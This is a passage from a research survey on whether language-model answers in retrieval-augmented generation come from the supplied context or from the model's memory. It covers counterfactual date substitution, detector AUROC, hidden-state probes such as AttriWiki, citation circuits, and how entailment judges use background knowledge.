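Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test the answer instead of the citation. They use counterfactual substitution, a refinement of Longpre and colleagues' name-swapping. A model first answers a question from five retrieved passages. The researchers then find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. They replace that number with a false one throughout the passages and ask the question again. If the new answer contains the false number, they label the claim contextual. If it still contains the original, they label the claim parametric, meaning it came from memory. They skip numbers that also appear in the question, which they cannot edit.

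For example, when passages about the Seljuk Empire were altered to contain the year 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still answered that the empire began in 1037, and cited two of the altered passages. When the date of the first iPhone was changed to 1967, the same model answered that the phone came out on June 29, 1967. The true answer about the empire came from the model's memory, so only the absurd answer about the iPhone is contextual.

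They tested six open models on 800 questions each from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Claims from memory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0 | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
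| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

Within the Qwen family, the share mostly rises with size, though the differences among the three largest models are less certain. Llama-3.1-8B's share is nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so size is not the only factor. All six models are small by present standards, and the trend would need to be tested on much larger models before anyone could assume it holds for them. The substitution test needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so researchers could run it on closed models too.

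The presence of a citation did not show whether a claim came from memory. In the four models with 3 billion parameters or more, 89% to 100% of memory-based claims carried a citation, about the same as for contextual claims. The citations for these memory-based claims all pointed to passages from which Abbas and colleagues had removed the claimed number.

These rates are much lower than those of Wallat and colleagues, but the two experiments measure different things. Planting a phrase tests whether a model will cite a document that offers no support, while replacing a fact tests whether the answer changes with the documents.

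### Why the rate depends on the edit

The rate also depends on how false the false number is. Abbas and colleagues varied the size of the change for two models.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

This is awkward for a causal definition. The model wrote its original answer before anyone edited the passages, so the answer's origin can't depend on the size of a later edit. The test must partly measure whether the model will accept an implausible date. Abbas and colleagues agree that "resistance to contradicting evidence" describes their measure better than origin does. They regard the smallest edits as the best approximation to origin, since a date only three years off is hardly implausible.

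The prompt also affected the rate. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages, from one to ten, had no clear effect.

An earlier version of the test contained a mistake that inflated some of the rates. It replaced the number in the body of each passage but not in the title. A passage entitled "2016 Summer Olympics" might therefore give the year as 2029 in its text, and a model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title, but the test would have labelled the answer as memory. Abbas and colleagues found the problem when human judges disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them for this reason. After they edited the titles too and excluded numbers that appeared in the question, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. On QAMPARI, a set of questions with many answers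 each, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 16.2% to 2.4%, although the 2.4% is based on only three claims. Older experiments that swapped names may have had a similar problem.

Some answers fit neither label. Qwen2.5-14B often gave both the altered number and the original, and added that the source seemed to be wrong. It once wrote that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired on December 20, 2029, then noted that this could be an error in the information it had received. It gave 140 such answers, about a quarter of its total, while no other model gave more than five. Even with the smallest edits, which made no date impossible, it gave 43 such answers.

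Abbas and colleagues count these answers as contextual because they assert the altered number. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three annotators who judged 120 of the model's answers tended to disagree with this choice. Their majority verdict differed from the automatic label on 20 answers, 15 of which followed the passage while questioning it. The problem seems to be using a single label for the whole answer. The date depends on the passages and the warning depends on what the model learned in training, so labeling them as separate atomic statements would make more sense.

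### Detecting claims that came from memory

Editing the passages and generating a second answer is too slow for everyday use, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a quicker signal. They compared ten methods on the same claims by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen memory-based claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen contextual one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

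| What the method measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whether the passages entail the claim | 0.51 |
| How much the claim's probability falls when one passage is deleted | 0.61 |
| How much all the passages together change the model's predictions for the sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| How much they change its predictions for the disputed number | 0.79 |

The entailment classifier performed at chance, and three others did little better. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That argument is sound for ordinary passages. If a document states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, even a perfect classifier will accept the citation, whether the model got "Berlin" from the document or from memory.

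It does not explain this experiment, though, because here the classifiers read the edited passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 memory-based claims had its number in the cited passage, whereas 96.5% of the cited contextual claims did. A perfect classifier would have rejected all the memory-based claims and accepted nearly all the contextual ones, for an AUROC close to 1. The classifiers failed because they did not detect changed numbers, a weakness that Aarnes and Setty also found. So the result is evidence against these classifiers but does not support the more general argument, which has to be judged on its reasoning.

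The best method compares how confident the model is about the next word with and without the passages, at the point in the answer where the disputed number appears. If the model is already confident of "1037" without the passages, adding them changes little, which suggests the number came from memory. The passages make a large difference if the model was unsure. Predictions made with the passages present were no use on their own, because the model is then confident in both cases.

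The average of 0.79 somewhat overstates the detector's performance. It includes 0.88 for the smallest model, which had only six memory-based claims. It also depends on the detector being told which number to examine. When Abbas and colleagues scored every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and used the most suspicious one, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

Deletion methods did worse. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. ContextCite, which scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, removes many random combinations of passages and estimates each passage's influence from the results. Deleting a passage changes very little if another passage or the model's memory supplies the same number. It also doesn't make the model choose between two numbers.

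Even the best signal has a basic limitation, which Abbas and colleagues found by also asking Qwen2.5-7B the questions with no passages at all. Their percentages imply the following counts:

| Without any passages | Followed the edited number | Repeated the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Model produced the original number | 191 | 29 |
| Model did not produce it | 199 | 6 |

The model could make 29 of the 35 memory-based claims without the context, but it could also make 191 of the contextual claims without it. The signal separates the rows of this table better than the columns, so it indicates what the model knew rather than what it used. Among the 220 claims in the top row, its AUROC for separating contextual from memory-based claims was only 0.65.

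### When flagging is worth it

A system could still use an imperfect detector to flag suspicious claims for a person to check. Whether this helps depends on the precision *p*, the share of flagged claims that really came from memory, and on how much worse it is to miss such a claim than to raise a false alarm. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed claim cost *c*. A correct flag then saves *c* and a wrong one costs 1, so the average gain per flag is

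$$pc - (1 - p) = p(1 + c) - 1$$

Flagging pays only if this is above zero, which means that

$$p > \frac{1}{1 + c}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, *c* is 1 and more than half the flags must be right. None of the six models reached this, and the best precision was 0.45, for Qwen2.5-14B. At that precision, 100 flags catch 45 memory-based claims and raise 55 false alarms, for a net loss of 10. If a missed claim is three times as bad as a false alarm, the required precision drops to 0.25, and the same 100 flags give a net gain of 3 × 45 − 55 = 80.

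A cost ratio of 3 is plausible, since a false alarm only makes someone check a sound citation. But precision was lower for the other models. At that ratio, flagging cut the total cost by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, by 7% or less for two other models, and not at all for the remaining three. Qwen2.5-14B had an advantage because about one in five of its scored claims came from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, only one in twelve did, so a detector of the same quality would raise many more false alarms for each claim it caught.

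### When either source would have been enough

The table of 425 claims also shows a problem with the second view. Suppose that a document gives Berlin as the capital of Germany and that the model would answer "Berlin" without it. If an experimenter deletes the document, the answer stays the same, so it does not seem to depend on the document. If the experimenter instead changes "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the document, the model may answer "Bonn", so the original answer does seem to depend on the document. Both are reasonable tests of dependence, but they can give opposite results for the same answer.

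Deleting all the passages and editing them led to different classifications for 197 of the 425 claims, or 46%. For 191 of these, Qwen2.5-7B gave the original number when it had no passages but switched to the false number when the passages contained it. For the other 6, it did the reverse. A causal definition therefore has to specify which change to the context counts.

The same difficulty arises when a document repeats a fact. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied long documents such as a survey report that gives one figure, 92%, in two charts and two sentences. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and covered up the place that the benchmark listed as the source. Across the four models, 76% to 94% of the answers were still correct. When they covered every copy they had found, only 20% to 53% were correct. For each model, between 41% and 56%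 of the answers were correct after the first step but wrong after the second. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, but the effect is large.

Yuan and colleagues point out that when the context contains several copies of a fact, covering one copy shows whether the answer depends on that copy, and covering all of them shows whether it depends on the fact. Neither test can show which copy the model used. The model's memory works like another copy, except that nobody can cover it.

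Trinh and colleagues demonstrated this by training three models further on a set of cybersecurity texts, then asking them 1,987 questions. Each question came with three passages from those texts and three from texts held back from the training. After the extra training, the three methods that measure changes in the answer's probability tended to give the passages lower scores, so a low score could mean either that a passage was irrelevant or that the model already knew its contents. Trinh and colleagues also adapted four methods to guess which passages the models had trained on. The best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the labels record only what a model had trained on, even high accuracy would not have shown what the model used to answer.

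Finding the evidence for an answer is easier than finding its cause. *Jevidence* (2026) presents a method that learned only from leave-one-out scores but agreed with human judges more often than leave-one-out did about which evidence was relevant. Its advantage came from questions where the evidence was redundant or where the model did not rely on the context. When the model did not rely on the context, the evidence the method marked supported the answer but can't have produced it.

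### The first view's reply

Defenders of the behavioural definition can answer that it measures whether the context supports a statement and does not claim to identify where the statement came from. This holds for the 2025 version, which Tao and colleagues call "behavioral only", but not for the 2024 version. Measuring support has an advantage when the document and the model's memory agree, as in the Berlin example. An entailment test classifies "Berlin" as contextual without a second run or a decision about whether to delete or edit text. The two views agree once an experimenter has edited the passages, since "1037" is then both unsupported and from memory, and "1967" is both supported and from the passages. They disagree mainly when the document and the model's memory agree, and in those cases the causal tests conflict with one another.

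Knowing that the context supports a statement is not enough to predict how a model will respond to a new document. A hospital about to revise a guideline needs to know whether the model's answers will change too. It can find out by putting the revised text in the context and asking again, although this will not establish where the earlier answers came from.

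## Third view: the model's internal states show the source

The third view is that the source of an answer can be identified from the model's internal states. If reading a fact from the context and recalling one from training produce different states, software could detect the source while the model is writing, without editing documents or asking the question twice.

Examining the model's internal states would help most in cases like the Berlin example, where the document and the model's memory agree and causal tests can conflict. On the third view, "Berlin" is contextual if the process that produced it drew on the document. Van Dort and Heuss argue that only the internal states can settle such cases, because a model can write the same text whether or not it used the document.

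### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers; Llama-3.1-8B has 32. For every token, the model keeps a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers that each layer updates. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. A name in a document can influence the answer only through these heads. Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, which changes each token's hidden state separately. Many researchers think these networks hold associations learned in training, such as the one between Germany and Berlin.

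A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states. Researchers collect answers whose source they believe they know, save the hidden state at a chosen token, and label each one as contextual or parametric. The simplest probe then estimates the probability *p* that an answer is parametric:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here **h** is the hidden state, **w** holds one weight for each number in **h**, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only **w** and *b*, not the language model. The probe learns whatever difference best separates the two groups of examples, which may not be the source.

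Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, used knowledge conflicts to label answers. They gave a model a false statement that contradicted its usual answer, then asked about the same fact. They labelled the response contextual if the model repeated the false answer and parametric if it gave its usual one. A probe trained on these labels may learn how a model handles contradictions, which are rare in ordinary retrieved text.

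### AttriWiki

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided conflicts by building a dataset, AttriWiki, that was meant to leave the model only one usable source for each answer. They took passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and up to three names from each passage, then tested whether the model could produce each name when the prompt did not contain it. For King Henry III, who appears in a passage about the Battle of Evesham, they used three prompts:

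- a dialogue in which Alice can't remember who was king during the battle and Bob is about to tell her
- a direct question
- the passage itself, cut off just before the king's name

If the model gave the right name in any of these tests, they counted the name as known. Otherwise they counted it as unknown.

For a known name, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini removed every mention from the passage, so the tested model had to recall it. For an unknown name, GPT-4o-mini left the name in place and removed a different one, so that signs of editing would not reveal the label. It then added an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", for the tested model to complete. This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

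Removing a name from a passage can leave other clues to it. In the example that Brink and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, "United Kingdom" is removed from a passage about Winston Churchill, but Churchill's name and the title of Prime Minister remain. A model that completes this passage with "United Kingdom" has recalled the name, but it needed the passage to identify the country.

The probes read the hidden state at either the first token the model generated or the last token of the name. Brink and colleagues trained three kinds of probe. One applied the formula above to the final layer. Another applied it to a weighted average of all the layers and also learned the layer weights. The third also averaged the layers but replaced the formula with a small neural network. No Wikipedia article supplied examples to both the training and test sets.

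The scores below are macro-F1, the average of a probe's F1 scores for parametric and contextual answers. The F1 score for parametric answers combines the share of the probe's "parametric" labels that are right with the share of parametric answers it labels correctly. The score for contextual answers is calculated the same way. A perfect probe scores 1.

| Model and position | Final layer | All layers, formula | All layers, neural network |
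|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, first token | 0.841 | 0.919 | 0.922 |
| Mistral-7B, first token | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.933 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, first token | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, end of name | 0.854 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Mistral-7B, end of name | 0.904 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, end of name | 0.867 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

Using all the layers improved the score by 5 to 9 points, while the neural network added at most 1.4 more. The averaged probes relied mainly on layers in the middle and upper-middle of each model.

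Some of the probes' success could come from the wording of the passages. To check, Brink and colleagues trained classifiers on the text alone, and these scored 0.65 to 0.68, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Passages with parametric answers used more general vocabulary, such as words for countries and nationalities. The probes did much better than the text classifiers, so they must have used other information as well.

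The formula-based probe, reading the first token, also worked on two sets of questions it had not been trained on. In SQuAD, each question comes with a paragraph containing the answer, and the researchers excluded questions the model could answer without it. The probe labelled 92% to nearly 100% of these answers as contextual. On WebQuestions, which has no paragraphs, it labelled 96% to nearly 100% as parametric. These results are limited evidence, because a probe that only detected whether there was a paragraph would get everything right. In a better test, the researchers paired questions the model could already answer with random paragraphs, and the probe still labelled 92% of the answers as parametric.

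### When the model uses the wrong source

Brink and colleagues then compared the probe's labels with whether the answers were correct. When the model could answer without the paragraph and the paragraph was irrelevant, errors were up to about 70% more common among answers that the probe labelled contextual. When the model couldn't answer without the paragraph, errors were about 30% more common among answers labelled parametric. These are relative increases, so a 70% increase could be a rise from 10% to 17%. They also don't show that using the wrong source caused the errors, since a confusing question could lead to both.

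The 30% is suspiciously small because the model had failed to answer these questions without the paragraph, so answers that came from memory should almost all have been wrong. Unless the model also got most of the other answers wrong, many of the answers labelled parametric must have been correct, and the model must have used the paragraph to get them. The probe labelled few SQuAD answers parametric, so its overall accuracy could be high even if this label is unreliable.

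### Familiarity or source?

A more basic problem with AttriWiki is that all its parametric answers are names the model can recall, while all its contextual answers are names it failed to produce in the tests. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether a name is familiar rather than where the answer came from.

It is easy to detect from a model's hidden states whether a name is familiar to it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond almost exclusively to known or to unknown names. One responds to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used the hidden states of a model with 1.5 billion parameters to distinguish well-known Polish entities from invented ones. Under the strictest marking, that model answered none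 of 42 questions about the well-known entities correctly. A familiar name can therefore produce a clear signal even when the model can't correctly answer questions about it.

Two of Brink and colleagues' results count against this explanation. In one test, they gave the model SQuAD questions it could answer from memory, along with the paragraph containing each answer. A familiarity detector should label these answers parametric, but the probe labelled 87.1% of them contextual.

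Brink and colleagues also applied the AttriWiki probe to conflicts like those that Tighidet and colleagues used. In these conflicts the model already had its own answer, so its familiarity with the subject could not show which answer it would give. Although the AttriWiki probe had never trained on a conflict, it scored between 0.77 and 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the earlier probe. On company facts, however, it scored only 0.37 for Mistral and 0.54 for Llama. Brink and colleagues attribute these low scores to the lack of company facts in AttriWiki, but if the probe detected only the source, its scores should not depend so much on the topic.

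Both results could also arise if the probe detects whether the answer repeats a name from the context. In AttriWiki, the passage always contains the contextual names and never the parametric ones. Likewise, in the conflicts, only the false answer appears in the prompt, not the usual one. Anyone could label these examples correctly by searching the prompt for the answer, without looking inside the model.

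Brink and colleagues tested this with decoys, paragraphs that contain the right answer in an unrelated statement. On Llama, the formula-based probe's accuracy fell to 72.4% and the neural network's to 54.1%. A probe that relied entirely on repetition should have failed almost completely, so the formula-based probe seems to detect something more. The test is imperfect, though, because a language model gives a higher probability to any word, even an irrelevant one, that has appeared in its context. The decoy may therefore have contributed to some answers counted as parametric.

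The 87.1% is the most interesting result and the hardest to check, because nobody knows which source the model used when both could supply the answer. When Abbas and colleagues altered dates, Qwen2.5-7B followed the passages for almost the same share of the claims that it could also make without them, but the two figures come from different questions and tests. Even on the same questions, matching figures would not show that the probe had labelled the right answers as contextual.

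### Copying and recall inside the model

The case for probes would be stronger if researchers could identify which parts of a model use the context and which use knowledge stored in its parameters. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for these parts in Llama-2-7B, using answers that people had checked against retrieved documents. They focused on copying heads, which are attention heads that carry information from one token to another, and on feed-forward networks in the later layers.

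For each attention head, one study took the 10% of context tokens that received the most attention and measured how similar their hidden states were to that of the token being written. High similarity suggests that the model used the context. For each feed-forward network, the study measured how much the network changed the model's predictions for the next token, and treated a large change as a sign of stored knowledge.

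Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher average scores for grounded answers than for ungrounded ones. The later feed-forward networks changed the predictions more in ungrounded answers. Further analysis suggested that the heads usually found the right part of the document but that the model lost the information before finishing the answer. Sun and colleagues also disrupted the copying heads and amplified these feed-forward networks. Both changes reduced the likelihood of grounded answers more than the same changes to other heads and networks did.

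These measures are indirect. A feed-forward network can change a prediction by processing something from the document, and Sun and colleagues call their scores "intuitive proxies". The combined method detected ungrounded answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82 across three Llama models on this dataset, just 0.02 to 0.04 above the best competing method. The human labels recorded whether the documents supported each answer, so even a perfect result would have shown only that.

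Other studies disagree about how separate reading and recall are. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) identified the components a model used for some kinds of question, then disabled them and tested other kinds. Accuracy dropped sharply when the model had to read the answer from a passage, which suggests that most such questions share the same components. Recall from memory varied somewhat more between kinds of question. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) sorted attention heads into in-context and parametric ones, and used them to trace where answers came from. But *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that highly influential heads contribute to both reading and recall at once. This overlap makes it harder to identify a source from the heads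 that were active, but probes could still work because they need only a detectable difference in the hidden states.

*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that different attention heads carry contextual and parametric knowledge. Both kinds can remain present through the layers, and traces of both persist even when the sources conflict. When the sources agree, their contributions add up, and the total determines how strongly they influence the answer. If these findings hold, the document and the model's memory may both have contributed to "Berlin", and a probe that has to choose one label would hide this.

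### How a model adds a citation

Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to study why citations can follow matching words. They ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on the same question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one of the same form. They copied parts of the internal state from one run into the other and measured how much closer the model came to opening a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence.

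For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." An early layer marked "Uganda" in the document, and the model carried this mark to "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but replacing the hidden state at that one word was enough to restore or remove the citation. Later layers combined this signal with others. Disrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but no single head could restore it.

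Van Dort and Heuss could also control the citations. When the model had left out a citation, strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored it in over 90% of cases, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Weakening a set of components by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On questions that needed several documents, the same approach raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents, but only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

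This supports the idea that citing and answering are partly separate, because changing one had little effect on the other. It doesn't show that the citations were post-rationalised, because Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced "Kampala". The model may have read the name in the document and then used the match to decide whether to cite. Matching names would often lead it to the right document.

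### Limits of current probes

Probes require access to a model's internals, so users of a closed model can't run them. The model's developer could, at low cost. Brink and colleagues added Qwen to AttriWiki for $2.33 in GPT-4o-mini fees and about ten hours on one graphics processor, and running a trained probe adds almost no computation to generating an answer. But each model needs its own probe, and retraining the model often means retraining the probe.

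All three models in AttriWiki have 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, and the results may not hold for larger ones. The probes learned from short answers that name a person, place or thing. AttriWiki leaves out quantities, so it has no examples like the 117 passengers in GPT-4o's answer about the Boeing 717. Brink and colleagues say their method struggles with more natural text, where an answer may not contain a clear name at which to read the hidden state.

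### An experiment to separate knowing from using

A better test would keep the name's familiarity and its presence in the context constant. Suppose a passage states that Mara, a fictional traveller, gets off her train in Berlin. To answer where Mara gets off, the model must take "Berlin" from the passage. To answer what the capital of Germany is, it must recall "Berlin", because the passage doesn't include that fact. The passage and the answer are the same in both cases, so a probe that detects only familiarity or repetition could not distinguish them. The experiment would need many such pairs, and a text-only classifier to check whether the label could be predicted from the wording of the questions.

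Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) used part of this design in *To Copy or Not to Copy*. In one example, the model was asked which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (Antarctica). One passage falsely placed the ridge in "the continent of Dublin", while another mentioned Dublin's rainy gardening season. Both contained "Dublin", but only the first offered it as an answer. From the average difference between the hidden states in such cases, they built a signal that they could add to the model to make it copy from the context or recall from memory. Inducing copying was easier than restoring recall, which took a much stronger signal and made the model's output less fluent.

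Adding a signal in this way matters because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that perfectly separated questions about real places and things from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". But when they shifted the model's hidden states along the average difference between the two groups, the model refused fewer questions and made up more answers.

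Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, offer a way to test whether the model uses a signal. They gave models a passage stating that Paris is in England, asked where Paris is, and changed only the instruction to follow or ignore the passage. In one layer of each model, they found a single direction in the hidden states that controlled whether the model answered "England" or "France". The same direction also worked in versions of the models that had not been specially trained for the task.

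If a probe passed the test with Mara's train, researchers could alter the signal it detects and see whether the model switched sources in similar conflicts. A switch would show that the model uses that signal. It would still not directly confirm the probe's label when a document correctly gives Berlin as the capital of Germany, because the model would answer "Berlin" whichever source it used.

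## What the parametric class contains

The parametric class contains the memorised facts, generalisations and new inferences that Tao and colleagues list. It also contains inventions, which nothing in the context or elsewhere supports.

All of these can arise from a single patient's record. Suppose a model summarises a record showing that a woman started warfarin on 3 March and ibuprofen on 10 March. Warfarin slows blood clotting. Ibuprofen, a common painkiller, can damage the stomach lining and weakens clotting, so taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding. The record contains none of this background.

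| Statement in the summary | What could support it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| She started ibuprofen a week after warfarin | The record alone | Contextual |
| Warfarin slows blood clotting | A memorised fact | Parametric |
| Her risk of bleeding is raised | The record and a medical premise | Parametric |
| She has atrial fibrillation | A generalisation about people who take warfarin | Parametric |
| She had a stomach bleed in 2019 | Nothing | Parametric |

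The statement about the week is an inference too, but a reader needs only the two dates to make it. The statement about bleeding needs more. Write *R* for the record, *M* for the premise that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, and *s* for the statement about this woman. With ⊨ for "entails",

$$R \nvDash s, \qquad M \nvDash s, \qquad R \cup \{M\} \vDash s$$

The premise alone is not enough because it is about the two drugs and not about her. So the statement counts as parametric on the first view, even though a model could hardly have reached it without the record. On the second view it would be contextual, since deleting ibuprofen from the record should make the warning disappear. It would be contextual on both views if software added a leaflet on drug interactions to the context.

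Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, is a common reason for prescribing warfarin, but there are others, such as a clot in the leg. A model that infers atrial fibrillation from a warfarin prescription is making what *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) calls a statistical generalisation. In the paper's example, a model's training text says that Mary grew up in France, went to French schools and wrote books in French, but never gives her native language. The model should still assume that it is French. This is not an entailment, because the rule behind the assumption has exceptions.

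"Knowledge" is a poor name for some of these statements, such as the false one about the stomach bleed, because people normally use the word only for things that are true. In 2024, Tao and colleagues asked models about the pro-Palestinian university protests of that April, which were probably not in the models' training data. Most replied that they lacked information, but Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x22B answered confidently. The models were given no context, so every sentence of those answers counts as parametric knowledge.

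The parametric class also includes misreadings of the context. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) gives the example of a news story about a title fight between Conor McGregor and José Aldo. The fight was Aldo's eighth defence of his belt, but a model's summary called it McGregor's eighth. The story does not entail this, so the statement counts as parametric, even though the number eight almost certainly came from the story. "Parametric output" would therefore be a safer term for the whole class than "parametric knowledge".

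### How much background knowledge the judge may use

Whether the bleeding statement is parametric depends on what the judge of entailment may assume. In *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (Romanov and Shivade, 2018), clinicians read one sentence from a patient's medical history and wrote statements that were definitely true, possibly true or definitely false of the patient. They were told to use medical knowledge and common sense, so from "Patient has type II diabetes" they could conclude that the patient has a chronic condition. Under these instructions, the warfarin record entails a raised risk of bleeding.

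Ding and colleagues, by contrast, let their annotators use knowledge of the language, but not of the world, to decide what a document entails. This excludes the medical premise, but some cases remain doubtful. For example, "She takes an anticoagulant" might follow from the meaning of the word "warfarin", or it might require a fact about the drug.

The argument is older than today's language models. In formal logic, a text entails a statement only if the statement is true in every possible world where the text is true. Researchers who built the early entailment tests used a looser standard, asking what a typical reader with common background knowledge would infer is most likely true. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) recounts how Zaenen and colleagues objected in 2005 that the standard had to specify how much world knowledge it allowed. Manning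 replied in 2006 that annotators should make the inferences they would make in ordinary life, and most later datasets took his approach.

The choice affects every CK score. Let *B* be the background knowledge that the judge may use and *C* the context. A statement *s* is then contextual if

$$C \cup B \vDash s$$

Adding facts to *B* can move statements from the parametric class to the contextual one, but never the other way. If *B* contained every fact about the world and the context contained no errors, every true statement would be contextual, and the CK score would measure factual correctness instead of grounding. If *B* were empty, a judge could not conclude that an aircraft with two jet engines is a twinjet. A usable definition of *B* must fall between these extremes, but Tao and colleagues do not specify which facts it should include.

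Ding and colleagues' results indicate how much this can matter. They collected 412 summaries by several models, including GPT-5, and annotated all 2,044 sentences.

| Relation to the document | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| The document alone supports the sentence | 74% |
| The document and outside knowledge together support it | 9% |
| Neither supports it, but the document does not contradict it | 12% |
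| The document contradicts it | About 3% |

The remaining sentences were ambiguous or contained no factual claim. A sentence in the second row states that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. The document mentions only his six green jackets, so the reader has to know that Masters winners receive one. A judge allowed to use such knowledge would class 83% of the same sentences as contextual instead of 74%. The models had instructions to use only the document, so the share could differ for open-ended answers.

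This scheme divides the parametric class differently from Tao and colleagues' list. "Warfarin slows blood clotting" would go in the second row with the raised risk of bleeding, because outside knowledge supports it with or without the record. The guess about atrial fibrillation would go in the third row with the invented stomach bleed, because the record and medical knowledge make the guess likely but do not entail it.

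A software judge's background knowledge is whatever it learned in training. The language models that Ding and colleagues tested as judges mostly accepted second-row sentences as supported by the document. A judge that has learned about drug interactions might accept the bleeding statement for the same reason, without indicating that it had supplied the premise itself.

They also tested INFUSE, the method that CoPE adapts. They left out the second-row and ambiguous sentences and scored each method by averaging its accuracy on supported sentences with its accuracy on unsupported ones. INFUSE scored 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing, while GPT-5 scored 82.5%. INFUSE's low score adds to the doubts about CoPE's accuracy.

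### Where human judges disagree

Even people following the same instructions disagree about entailment. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed each sentence pair, drawn from five datasets, to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. After removing unreliable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

The ratings for most pairs clustered around one value, as they should if disagreement were only carelessness, but 20% of pairs had a substantial second cluster. People disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something has to be forceful. The clusters also helped predict ratings that the researchers had held back, so they were not accidents of the sample. For pairs with two clusters, a majority vote would hide a stable difference in how people read the sentence.

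More context did not reduce disagreement between raters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people single words, then sentences, then full paragraphs, and the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts take more effort to read, which may explain part of the rise. The ratings' tendency to split into clusters grew between words and sentences but not between sentences and paragraphs.

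Specialists agree more often. In Romanov and Shivade's study, two radiologists judged 552 pairs and reached a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But most of their disagreements were between "definitely true" and "maybe true", which is also the boundary between the contextual and parametric classes. One radiologist would think of what is generally true, and the other would think of an exception, such as a patient who was lying or pregnant.

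*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes rewriting an ambiguous sentence in each of its possible senses and judging each version separately. Ding and colleagues did something similar, for example with a summary stating that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests but not if it is the date of the move, so the annotators kept both labels. Fewer than 1% of their sentences needed both labels, far below 20%, but two trained annotators with detailed rules will find fewer readings than 50 members of the public with hardly any rules. Strict rules can produce a consistent boundary that differs from the one readers would draw.

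### Stored facts and recalled facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) try to divide the class by what the model has learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, they ask whether a model that gets a fact wrong never stored it or stored it but failed to recall it. They call storage "encoding" but test it only through the model's outputs, so the method works on closed models.

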